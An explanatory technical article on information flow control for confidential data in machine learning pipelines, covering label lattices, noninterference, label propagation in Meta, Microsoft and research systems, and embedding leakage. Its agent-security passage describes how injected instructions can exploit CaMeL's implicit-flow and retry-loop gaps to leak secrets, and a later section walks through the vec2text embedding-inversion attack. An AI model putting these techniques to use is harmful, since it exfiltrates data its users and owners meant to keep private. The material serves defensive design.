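# Information flow control and taint tracking for confidential data in machine learning pipelines

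## Labels, lattices and noninterference

Information flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where information goes after someone has legitimately obtained it. An information flow control system labels each piece of data with who may learn it, and uses those labels to determine the label of anything computed from the data. The idea dates from the 1970s, when researchers wanted military computers to keep top secret material out of unclassified files. It matters again because companies now feed internal documents to machine learning systems that search them, summarize them and learn from them. Each of these operations produces new data with no record of who may read it.

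The usual protection for a confidential file is an access control list, which names the people who may open it. The system checks this list when someone opens the file, but doesn't control what they do with the contents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, write that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. For example, someone with permission can open a payroll file, paste a column of salaries into a new document and save it in a shared folder. The new document takes its access list from the folder, so people who can't open the payroll file may be able to read the salaries, even though no access check has failed. Sabelfeld and Myers note that granting access only to programs that will never pass the data on improperly would require already knowing how information flows through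 those programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the same point about sandboxes for AI agents. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach the data, but another mechanism has to constrain what the agent does with it afterwards.

Documents in storage normally have access lists, but those lists don't cover what a machine learning pipeline produces from the documents. Chunking cuts each document into passages short enough to search. Embedding turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Retrieval finds the stored passages most relevant to a user's question and places them in the context, which is all the text that a language model receives for one call. In summarization, the model writes a shorter text from that context. Fine-tuning continues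 the training of an existing model on the documents, which adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher.

### Three readers and three documents

Suppose a company has three employees, Ann, Ben and Carol. All three may read the staff handbook, but only Ann and Ben may read the payroll file, and only Ann and Carol may read the merger memo. The simplest label for a document is its reader set, the list of people who may read it, so the payroll file is labeled {Ann, Ben} and the memo is labeled {Ann, Carol}.

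Now Ann asks an assistant for a page on what the merger would do to salaries, and the assistant draws on the payroll file and the memo. Ben may not read the page, because it could tell him what is in the memo. Carol may not read it, because it could tell her what people earn. That leaves Ann. The label of the combined text is the intersection of the two reader sets:

{Ann, Ben} ∩ {Ann, Carol} = {Ann}

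Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, use this same rule in a command shell for AI agents.

Three people give eight possible reader sets, which can be ordered by how restrictive they are. The set {Ann, Ben, Carol} is at the bottom, for data that everyone may read. The three pairs are above it, then the three single-reader sets, and the empty set is at the top, for data that nobody may read. Each step upward removes one reader, so smaller sets are higher and more restrictive. A ⊑ B means that label B is at least as restrictive as label A, which for reader sets means that everyone in B is also in A.

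Any two labels in this arrangement have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. For reader sets, the join is the intersection. They also have a meet, written ⊓, which is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either. For reader sets, the meet is the union. An ordering in which every pair has a join and a meet is a lattice. Military levels such as secret and top secret form a simple lattice in which any two levels can be ranked. The payroll file and the merger memo can't be ranked this way because they are secret from different people, and neither is more secret than the other. Joining labels can also produce the empty set, which is at the top of the lattice. For example, combining the payroll file with a letter that only Carol may read produces a text that nobody may read, although each source had a reader.

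The rule for using such labels comes from Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. When a program computes a value from sources a₁ to aₙ and puts it in a place b, the join of the sources' labels must be able to flow into the label of b:

ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊑ ℓ(b)

When labels are sets of permitted readers, everyone who can read the destination must have permission to read every source. Ann's page, labeled {Ann}, therefore cannot go into a folder that she shares with Ben. If the folder's label is fixed, the system blocks the write. If the label can change, the system raises it to {Ann}, and Ben loses access to the folder. Denning noticed that raising the label also leaks a little information, since Ben can see that the folder has disappeared.

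Denning also argued that flow rules are inconsistent unless they form a lattice. If data may pass from A to B and from B to C, a ban on passing it from A to C achieves nothing, because the data can go through B. Similarly, if a program may store a + b in some place but may not store a there, it can get around the ban by setting b to zero. When the rules form a lattice, a sequence of operations is safe whenever each operation is safe on its own, so an engineer can check a pipeline one stage at a time.

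### Flows that copy nothing

In Denning's model, information flows from a to b whenever a affects the value of b. Copying is the obvious case, and she calls it an explicit flow. An implicit flow passes through a program's choices instead. Suppose the merger memo may or may not mention a company called Birch, and Ben may read the variable `notice` but not the memo:

```
notice := "no"
if memo mentions "Birch" then notice := "yes"
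```

Neither word stored in `notice` comes from the memo, but Ben still learns whether the memo mentions Birch. Raising the label of `notice` to that of the memo whenever the second assignment runs prevents this leak only when the memo mentions Birch. Otherwise, the assignment never runs and `notice` keeps its old label, so Ben can read "no" and learn that the memo does not mention Birch.

One might hope that such a leak at least works only some of the time. Denning reproduces a program by J. S. Fenton that ends this hope. Let `a` be secret, and let `b` and `c` start out false and public:

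```
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If `a` is true, the first assignment does not run, so `c` stays false and public. The second assignment then runs and sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because the condition depends only on `c`, which is public. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the second assignment does not run, and `b` stays false and public. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, with a public label.

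Denning's solution was to analyze the program before it runs, find every variable that a branch could change, and raise the labels of those variables whether or not the branch is taken. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that something like this is necessary because a monitor has information about only one execution, whereas confidentiality depends on what would have happened in the others.

Some defenses for AI agents still have this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies it in CaMeL, a well-known defense against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so injected code can determine whether an account balance exceeds a threshold and email the answer. FIDES, another agent defense, by design does not track secrets that pass through control flow.

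This is the main practical difference between taint tracking and full information flow control. Taint tracking follows marked data through a running system by copying the mark onto each result. It usually follows only data dependencies, so it catches the pasted salary column but misses the Birch notice. Usage varies, and Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) treat the two names as synonyms in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. The distinction is still worth keeping, because taint tracking is a reasonable guard against accidents but gives no guarantee against someone who deliberately leaks a secret through a choice that depends on it.

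A cruder method covers most implicit flows by joining the labels of everything a process has read and putting the result on everything it writes. This requires no knowledge of what the process did internally. Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, applies the method to shell commands, recording which files and network sources a command reads and joining their labels without examining the command's logic. It is hard to see another starting point for a language model. If a model is asked whether the memo mentions Birch and answers "no", the answer reveals information about the memo, as the two-line program does, but a search for copied memo text in it will find nothing. The join of the whole context covers that answer. It does not cover the information revealed when a process writes nothing, and Denning showed that Fenton's trick still works when two processes each run half of it and the labels of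 one do not carry over to the other.

### Noninterference

The rules so far describe how to compute labels, but not what the rules should achieve. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition, called noninterference. It describes a computer system as an abstract machine with a state. Users change the state by issuing commands, and the state determines what each user sees. One group of users, with a given set of commands, is noninterfering with a second group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group sees.

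The formal test compares two runs from the same initial state. One run executes a sequence of commands w. The other executes w′, which is w without the commands in the set that members of the first group issued. The system passes if, for every possible w, every member of the second group sees the same output after both runs. In the example, the first group is Ann and Carol, the set contains the commands that create or edit the merger memo, and the second group is Ben. Ben's screen must look the same whether or not Ann or Carol created or edited the memo.

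Noninterference is a strict standard. Goguen and Meseguer point out that if a file did not exist at first, it must still appear not to exist to a user protected from interference, whatever others have done since. Even an error message that Ben lacks permission to open "merger memo" is a violation, because it reveals that the file exists. Their definition of a security policy allows exceptions, however. A policy is a set of noninterference assertions, and an assertion can exempt particular commands, such as one that releases a document.

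Later work on programming languages restated the idea as a comparison of two runs of the same program. If the inputs differ only in their confidential part, an observer of the public output should be unable to tell the runs apart. Fenton's program fails this test because changing `a` changes `b`.

Learning systems need a further adjustment, because training and text generation both involve chance, and two runs on identical data can give different answers. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, therefore compare probabilities. Let D be a collection of documents and U a group of users. Write D_U for the documents that every member of U may read:

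D_U = {d ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

For Ben alone this is the handbook and the payroll file. For Carol alone it is the handbook and the memo. For Ben and Carol together, working on a shared draft, it is only the handbook. Now let f(x, D, U) be the answer that the system gives to a query x from the users U, where f includes any training on D as well as the answering. The system satisfies probabilistic noninterference if, for every group U, every query x, every pair of collections D and D′ and every set of answers S,

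D_U = D′_U ⟹ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

Informally, if two collections agree on everything that U may read, the output distributions for U must be equal. For example, if D is the company's files and D′ is the same files without the merger memo, the documents Ben may read are the same in both. If he asks whether to expect a restructuring, and the assistant says yes with probability 0.30 when the memo exists and 0.29 when it does not, the system violates this requirement.

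It is not enough to require that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is, as an example from Sabelfeld and Myers shows. A program outputs a secret four-digit PIN with some probability, and otherwise outputs a random four-digit number. The program passes this weaker test because every number is possible whatever the PIN is, but anyone who runs it often enough can identify the PIN as the most frequent output. The test would be nearly worthless for language models, which typically give almost any text some tiny probability.

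Nothing ensures that an ordinary model fine-tuned on all three documents and offered to all three employees meets the definition. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, observe that any part of the training data can affect a current model's output. They define noninterference in terms of security domains, which are groups of documents that share one access rule. A user's access policy lists the domains open to that user. If two training sets contain the same documents in those domains, models trained on them must give that user exactly the same output distribution. This makes noninterference stricter than differential privacy as used in practice, which allows one person's data to change the result slightly.

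Definitions also differ on whether the observer can see that a program has stopped. Tiwari and colleagues include this, but Garby and colleagues leave it out of their guarantee, which they proved for every program in a small language for AI agents and checked by computer. Leaving it out normally allows a leak of about one bit per run, but Garby and colleagues also describe how repeated runs can leak more. CaMeL's monitor sits inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody tracks, so an attacker can keep retrying, note each time whether the policy blocked the attempt, and assemble the whole secret one bit at a time.

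### Label creep, declassification and integrity

Joins only move labels upward. Suppose Ann's assistant keeps one long conversation. It reads the handbook, and the conversation's label is {Ann, Ben, Carol}. After it reads the payroll file, the label becomes {Ann, Ben}, and after the merger memo, {Ann}. Ann then asks for a note to all staff about holiday rules. The note needs only the handbook, but it is labeled {Ann}. This is label creep, the drift of labels toward the most restrictive value as a system combines data, until the labels no longer distinguish anything.

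How much label creep restricts a system depends a good deal on how finely the system separates one job from the next. Sabelfeld and Myers concluded in 2003 that creep makes run-time labeling too restrictive to be generally useful. That conclusion now seems too broad, even though language models look prone to creep because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, a single context can hold documents from many sources. Flowsh counts only the files that a command actually reads, not all those it could have read, and in tests by Kim and colleagues it needed 5 to 23 times fewer approval requests than sandboxes did.

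The other remedy is declassification, a deliberate and authorized step that gives data a less restrictive label. When labels are reader sets, this means adding readers. Ann reviews the page about the merger and salaries, finds that one paragraph contains only a published headcount, and releases that paragraph to Ben. Few useful systems can do without such steps. Even a login screen breaks strict noninterference, because the message "wrong password" depends on the stored password.

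An attacker may manipulate the release of data. Sabelfeld and Myers describe robust declassification, a condition under which an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who can only observe it. Kim and colleagues offer a similar policy that lets data go to people outside its reader set only if no untrusted input could have influenced the decision to send it.

To apply that policy, a system has to know which inputs are untrusted, and this calls for a second kind of label. Integrity labels record how far one can trust a piece of data, and they mirror confidentiality labels. Confidentiality keeps data from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out data that flows from the wrong sources. A result is trusted only if all its inputs are. *SPA* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, has both rules in one formula, where c stands for confidentiality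 and i for integrity:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Combining data raises its confidentiality and lowers its integrity. If the assistant combines the payroll file with a page from a supplier's website, the result takes the reader set {Ann, Ben} from the file and the mark "untrusted" from the page. Kim and colleagues put "untrusted" at the top of the integrity lattice rather than the bottom, so that both halves of the label combine by joins, but this changes only how the lattice is drawn.

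Integrity does not mirror confidentiality exactly. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity without outside interference, by computing something incorrectly. If a model misquotes the holiday allowance from a trusted handbook, the formula still labels the false sentence as trusted. This kind of integrity label is evidence of where a text came from, and only indirectly of whether it is right.

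### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference permits no flow, while a declassification step may permit any amount. *Belief in Information Flow* gives this as the reason for intermediate limits, such as a rule that at most k bits leak per execution. Quantitative information flow measures leakage as the observer's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose Ben knows that the merger memo names one of eight companies and considers each equally likely. His uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The assistant then tells him whether the company is Birch. The answer is yes with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty. It is no with probability 7/8, which leaves seven candidates, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. Ben's remaining uncertainty is on average 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the answer leaks about 0.54 bits. If he had asked whether the company was among the first four on the list,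 the answer would have leaked exactly 1 bit, so by this measure the Birch question looks about half as bad.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, warned that such averages can mislead, and proposed measuring an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before any question, Ben's chance is 1/8. After the Birch question it is 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4. After the question about the first four it is also 1/4, since four candidates always remain. Each question doubles his chance, which is a leak of 1 bit on Smith's measure, called min-entropy. If Ann fears that Ben will place one well-informed bet on the stock market, the relevant figure for the Birch question is 1 bit, not 0.54.

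Researchers have begun to apply such measures inside language models. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information flows from each part of the input to the output. In one example, an address in a user's private notes has no effect on the output. *GIF* scores it at zero, while an attention-based method gives it 9%.

A limit on what each answer reveals also gives little protection without a limit on the number of answers. Ben can ask about Birch, then about each other company on the list in turn, and have all 3 bits after at most seven questions.

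## Attaching labels and carrying them between systems

All of these rules start from documents that already have the right labels. A person or a program has to attach those labels first, and a join computed from a wrong label is wrong too. If the payroll file is mislabeled {Ann, Ben, Carol} when it enters the pipeline, Ann's page about the merger and salaries is labeled {Ann, Carol}. Carol can then read the salaries, even though every later step followed the rules.

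### Where labels come from

The easiest source of labels is the access list that the storage system already keeps. A pipeline can copy the list when it reads a file and use it as the reader set, but many access lists are too permissive. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's files and email, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts worry about how much that includes. A folder that someone once shared with the whole company may do no harm while nobody knows it exists, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

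A sensitivity label is a named level, such as "Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. Purview, Microsoft's system for such labels, can also encrypt a labeled file so that only certain teams can open it. The name alone does not block any use of the file. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop software from processing or sending certain content. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot uses the label.

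In a database, labels naturally attach to columns. Sesame (Dak Albab, Agvanian and colleagues, 2024), a research framework for web applications, lets a developer attach a policy to a column of homework answers and fills in details such as the author's name from each row. One declaration then covers every row, including future ones. This works less well for free text. If someone writes in the payroll table's comments column that a salary is frozen until the merger closes, the column's label of {Ann, Ben} is wrong for that row.

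Large companies have too much data to label by hand, so they also use automatic classifiers. Meta (2025) found that scanning data for patterns produced many false alarms, because a 64-bit integer might be a timestamp or a user's ID. Meta's *Privacy aware infrastructure in the AI native era* (2026) describes a field called `age`, which is a person's age in one system and the time that a cache keeps an entry in another. The language model that classified the field confused the two, and Meta's engineers couldn't reliably correct this by rewriting its instructions. They fixed the error by giving the model the code that defined the field and a record of where the data came from. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest using roughly 400 times as much computation.

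Accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier. If one field in a hundred is sensitive, a classifier that labels every field harmless is 99% accurate but finds none of the sensitive ones. Meta had a milder version of this problem and now also measures how many fields of each sensitive type the classifier finds. Even a perfect classifier would only identify the kind of data, so someone still has to decide that "salary" fields get the label {Ann, Ben}.

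### When a label is missing

A pipeline needs a default label for files that arrive without one. The most restrictive default is the empty reader set, which lets nobody read the file until someone labels it. The most permissive is the full reader set, {Ann, Ben, Carol}. With the restrictive default, a forgotten label soon leads to a complaint from someone who can't do their work, whereas with the permissive one, nobody notices until the data turns up in the wrong place.

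Joins increase the difference between the two defaults. Suppose a nightly job combines 10,000 files, one of which has no label. The restrictive default gives that file an empty set of readers, so the intersection of all the files' reader sets is also empty and nobody can use the result. The permissive default gives the file the set of all readers, so it has no effect on the result's label.

Sesame requires developers to mark harmless data with an explicit policy called `NoPolicy`, so a missing policy does not count as permission. However, developers must remember to wrap data from sources that Sesame does not support. Purview is more permissive. Bertram notes that an administrator cannot write a catch-all rule for unlabeled files. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control for January 2027 that would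 exclude unlabeled items from its Cowork assistant's answers if a classifier has already found them sensitive. A compromise is to guess a file's label from its location. Microsoft's *Doc library default labeling for SharePoint Online and Copilot* (2025) describes a default label that the owner of a document library can apply to all its unprotected Office and PDF files.

A company with years of unlabeled data can't enforce strict rules immediately without breaking existing systems. Policy Zones, an information flow control system that Meta built for its own infrastructure (Meta, 2024), therefore starts each new rule in a logging mode, which records violations but lets the data through. Engineers fix the violations and then switch on blocking.

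The restrictive default makes the most sense just before training. Operators can remove a mislabeled file from a search index the next day, but a model that has trained on the file may retain information from it. Leaving one unlabeled file out of a large training set does very little harm.

### From storage to a trained model

Policy Zones, Purview and Sesame attach labels to very different things:

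| System | What carries a label | What the system does with a forbidden flow | What happens at a training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Zones (Meta) | Tables, columns, rows and potentially single cells, as well as models | Logs it during rollout, then blocks it | The model inherits a label from its training data |
| Purview labels in Copilot (Microsoft) | Whole files and emails | Blocks it if encryption or a DLP rule forbids it | Copilot's inheritance rules cover documents, not training |
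| Sesame (Dak Albab and colleagues) | Single values inside a program | Blocks it | The program checks policies such as consent before training |

Meta's labels limit the purposes data may be used for rather than who may read it, because Meta built Policy Zones to ensure that it uses data only for purposes it has stated. These labels combine in much the same way as reader labels. When a job reads several datasets, Policy Zones checks the job's purpose against each dataset's limits, which is equivalent to checking it against the intersection of the permitted purposes.

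Meta (2025) follows records of when messages arrived, without their content, through the whole system. The program that logs these records has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`, and the queue it writes to must have the same label. From the queue, the records go into dated tables in a data warehouse, the company's central store for analysis. Batch jobs then process these tables and produce new ones, such as one that counts the messages each user sent per day.

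Most batch jobs are written in SQL. For each job, a parser identifies the tables the query reads and writes. A checking service compares the tables' labels and, if the flow is permitted, issues a signed token that the warehouse checks before it releases any data. An ordinary access check would show only that the user may read table A, while the token also shows that the service has approved the flow from table A to its destination.

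The same procedure covers feature tables, which hold the computed values that a model trains on. When a training job reads a labeled table, Policy Zones puts the label on the job and on everything the job writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. Model registries, which store trained models and their versions, can therefore keep a label with each model. If an engineer later loads a stored model to train it further, the new job gets the model's label. But Meta's engineers can override an inferred label, so the protection also depends on who may do that and when.

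Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes a stricter check for data from its AI glasses. A training job that uses this data starts only if every dataset in the job is permitted for the job's purpose. The check covers each dataset the job opens rather than each row, which keeps the computation low but makes the labels coarse.

Coarse labels lead to label creep. If the whole payroll table has one label, a count of employees per department inherits the restrictions on salaries, although it uses only the department column. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists handling different granularities to avoid label creep among the main design problems. Meta also allows reclassification, its term for declassification, for example after an expert has reviewed the output. Meta's first policy language was detailed enough to make most such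 exceptions unnecessary, but engineers couldn't work out why the system had blocked their jobs, so Meta switched to simple labels and more exceptions. This is easier to use, but more of the protection depends on people approving exceptions correctly.

Policy Zones also has trouble with jobs it cannot parse. A SQL query lists its inputs and outputs, but a program in a general-purpose language may do anything with what it reads. For these programs, Meta records the reads and writes and links them afterwards. When this fails, Meta goes back to keeping the data in separate stores.

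Sesame works inside the program. It wraps each sensitive value in a container with its policy, and ordinary code can't open the container or branch on the value inside, which also prevents leaks like the Birch notice. To compute with the value, a developer gives Sesame a small function. If an automatic analysis shows that the function cannot leak its inputs, Sesame runs it directly. Otherwise the developer can run it in a sandbox that can't send data out. Code that must send data out, for example to email a student, needs a reviewer's signature, and any later change to that code invalidates the signature. Sesame also checks the data's policy before such code runs.

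Dak Albab and colleagues tested this on four web applications. The analysis rejected all 18 functions that leaked data and accepted 66 of the 80 that didn't. One application trained a model on the grades of students who had consented. Training ran in a sandbox and took 55% longer than without Sesame, mostly because Sesame had to copy the grades into the sandbox. In Sesame, a result generally carries the policies of all its inputs, so the model would carry the policy of every grade it was trained on. The design protects against honest mistakes but not against a developer who wants to leak data.

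### One label for a document with several sources

Purview labels documents and combines their labels by a simpler rule than a join. According to Microsoft, a document that Copilot writes from several labeled files inherits the label with the highest priority. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that Copilot in Word has done this since early 2024, and that a release on July 1, 2026 extended inheritance to files that Copilot generates.

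The rule works if each label is stricter than the one below it, as with "General", "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential". It doesn't work if the payroll file is labeled "HR only", which encrypts it for Ann and Ben, and the merger memo is labeled "Deal team only", which encrypts it for Ann and Carol. If the company ranks "Deal team only" higher, Ann's page about the merger and salaries gets that label, and Carol can read what people earn. If it ranks "HR only" higher, Ben can read about the merger. The correct label is {Ann}, but the rule can only pick a label that one of the sources already has.

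According to Microsoft, Copilot doesn't add the text if it can't apply the inherited label, for example because the user doesn't have permission to change the label on an encrypted destination file.

### Where labels get lost

Labels are usually stored outside the data itself, in a file's properties or a database catalog, so a program that copies only the contents leaves the label behind. For example, if an engineer extracts the text of the payroll file for a training set, the new plain text file has no place for a label. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, recommends a separate "sidecar" file for datasets in such formats in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. This helps only if people copy both files.

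Labels also disappear between products that don't share them. Microsoft lists many such gaps in Copilot. Chat messages in a team workspace labeled "Confidential" don't inherit the label. Copilot Chat doesn't recognize labels on data from outside systems accessed through connectors. A label on a meeting invitation applies to the body but not to the date or the recipients, so someone who asks which meetings they have on Monday gets an unlabeled answer. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced inheritance for meeting transcripts and recordings from mid-2026, but only where an administrator turns it on.

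Meta has a fairly good remedy for exact copies. It uses its records of data flows to find copies in other systems and give them the same classification. Logs are harder, because programmers add them for debugging and rarely think of them as data storage. In an example from Meta, a web request loads protected data and writes it to two logs. The engineers label one log and remove the protected data from the other. Sesame guards against accidentally logging protected data by disguising the memory address of each protected value, so a logging library that dumps an object's raw bytes doesn't print the value.

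A cache can pass information between users. If an assistant saves its answer to Ann and reuses it whenever someone asks the same question, Ben may receive text that drew on the merger memo. The cache therefore needs to store the answer's label and check it on each reuse. Sesame reuses its sandboxes to save time, which creates a related problem. Data that one task leaves in memory could affect a later task with a weaker policy, so Sesame erases the memory between tasks.

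Evaluation sets are easy to overlook because they're a portion of the data that developers set aside to test a model. The model doesn't learn from these files, but they contain confidential data such as salaries, just as the training files do. A pipeline that labels only the training portion leaves the rest unprotected. C2PA suggests a separate record of origin for each of the training, test and evaluation portions.

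### Lineage and enforcement

Lineage is a record of which data went into which result. It can show, for example, that a payroll file fed a feature table, which fed version 3 of a model. Meta collects these records from its web servers, data warehouse, calls to language models and training jobs, down to individual checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the resulting graph has billions of links.

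A lineage record doesn't prevent a leak. If Carol uses version 3 on Tuesday and someone reads the lineage report on Wednesday, the company learns what went wrong, but Carol has already seen the answer. Meta had earlier combined lineage with ordinary access checks, and found that this could not catch transfers in real time and required too many manual audits. It now uses lineage mainly to find the places where Policy Zones should block flows. Lineage is still useful where nobody attached labels in time, because an engineer can trace a model back to its source documents and intersect their reader sets. However, a single missing link in the record can make a model look less restricted than it is.

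Signatures make such records harder to falsify. Under C2PA's scheme, the record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as its ingredients, and the record for a checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the data used since. Each record includes a hash, which is a short code computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since its author signed it, but not that the author listed every dataset. The author may also state in the record that others must not train on the model's output, but a training program can ignore this unless a separate mechanism enforces it.

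### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Enforcement can also fail when the labels are right. On January 21, 2026, Microsoft identified a fault, tracked as CW1226324, in which Copilot Chat summarized emails marked confidential. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that this happened even to customers with DLP policies, and that Microsoft acknowledged it in a notice to administrators. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, though sent messages often include the text of the emails they answer. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

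Microsoft said in its defense that nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). If so, the fault violated no reader set, because Ann asked about her own sent mail and only she saw the summary. But the customers' rules also covered which software could process a message, and a company may have good reasons for such a rule, such as a promise to a client. A reader set can't express that restriction unless it lists programs as well as people.

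## Chunking, embedding and retrieval

Suppose the payroll file and the merger memo reach the pipeline with correct labels. The pipeline splits them into chunks and stores each chunk with its embedding in an index, which the assistant searches whenever someone asks a question.

### Labels for chunks

A chunk can take its document's label because it contains nothing that the document doesn't, and for most documents this is all the labeling that chunking requires. Every chunk of the payroll file gets {Ann, Ben}, and every chunk of the memo gets {Ann, Carol}.

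This rule is too strict for a document that mixes material for different readers. A ten-page company report might contain one paragraph about the merger. If the whole report is labeled {Ann, Carol}, Ben loses access to all ten pages. Labeling each paragraph separately restores his access to the rest, but then a chunk's label depends on where the pipeline cuts the text. Many pipelines let neighboring chunks overlap by a few sentences to preserve context. A chunk that contains even one sentence of the merger paragraph needs the join of all the labels in it, which is {Ann, Carol}.

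Some newer techniques remove the benefit of paragraph labels. Contextual chunking adds a short description of the whole document to each chunk, and late chunking runs the embedding model over the whole document before dividing up the result. Both make every chunk depend on the merger paragraph, so every chunk needs the label of the whole report. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), credits both techniques with improving the data that retrieval systems search.

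Duplicates need a different rule. When the pipeline removes them, the copy it keeps should have the union of their reader sets, since everyone in the union may already read the text somewhere. Suppose someone copied the holiday rules from the handbook, labeled {Ann, Ben, Carol}, into the payroll file, labeled {Ann, Ben}. If the pipeline keeps only the payroll copy and its label, Carol can no longer find a text that she may read. *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) uses the union rule for files that have several names on one computer, so a user may search a file if at least one of its names is accessible to that user. The pipeline must still keep a record of both sources, because if the company deletes the holiday rules from the handbook, the label must shrink to {Ann, Ben}.

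### Whether an embedding can have more readers than its text

By Denning's rule, an embedding has the same label as its chunk, because the pipeline computes the embedding from the chunk. A less restrictive label would be useful to the many companies that keep their embeddings in a database that another company runs. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that storing embeddings this way is harmless because an embedding keeps the meaning of a text and discards the wording.

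Because an embedding preserves meaning, it can reveal a secret even if nobody reconstructs the text. If Ben obtains the embedding of a sentence in the merger memo, he can write eight sentences, one for each company that the memo might name, and embed them with the same model. The sentence whose embedding is closest to the one he obtained probably names the right company.

An attacker can often recover the wording too. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and the ability to run the embedding model on texts of their own choosing. They first embed a large number of public passages and use the pairs of passages and embeddings to train two language models. The attack then has three steps:

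1. The first model turns the stolen embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model to get the guess's own embedding.
3. The second model receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. From these it writes a corrected guess.

The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the guess stops improving. For example, a first guess at "The Birch merger closes in March" might be "Birch will complete its purchase in May". The two embeddings would be close but not equal, and the second model would use the difference between them to revise the guess. A stronger version keeps several guesses in each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

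In 2023, this stronger version recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly. A token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is about two dozen words. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test on 1,000 passages and got 94%. The first guess was never exactly right, but 50 rounds of correction raised the rate to 59%, and keeping several guesses raised it to 94%. They used the attack models that Morris and colleagues had released, so their study confirms the measurement but doesn't show that someone else could train an equally good attack.

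The attack was also less accurate on longer passages. On passages of about 81 tokens, embedded with an OpenAI model, it recovered only 8% exactly, and chunks in real systems are often longer. But on the same passages, the recovered words overlapped with the original ones by 84 on a scale of 100. Someone who read the output would learn most of what such a passage was about, although the attack might get a particular salary wrong. Unusual strings gave some protection. In a test on leaked passwords, the attack recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

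Elaasar and Lopes tested newer embedding models. They trained vec2text against two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base, an older open model. Training the attack on each commercial model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover 800 texts of each of five types, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing at the ends:

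| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are well below 92%, probably because Elaasar and Lopes ran a weaker attack, with at most five rounds of correction and one guess at a time, on different kinds of text. Their results are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could recover. They also don't show that newer embeddings are safer, since GTR-base, the model behind the 92% figure, has the lowest rate in every row here.

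The 47.4% figure also has limitations. The health-related texts were questions and instructions to a chatbot, not medical records, and many may have been easy to recover because they use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and didn't measure how often it recovered names or numbers, the details a company would usually want to protect. They recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and deletion rules as the source text.

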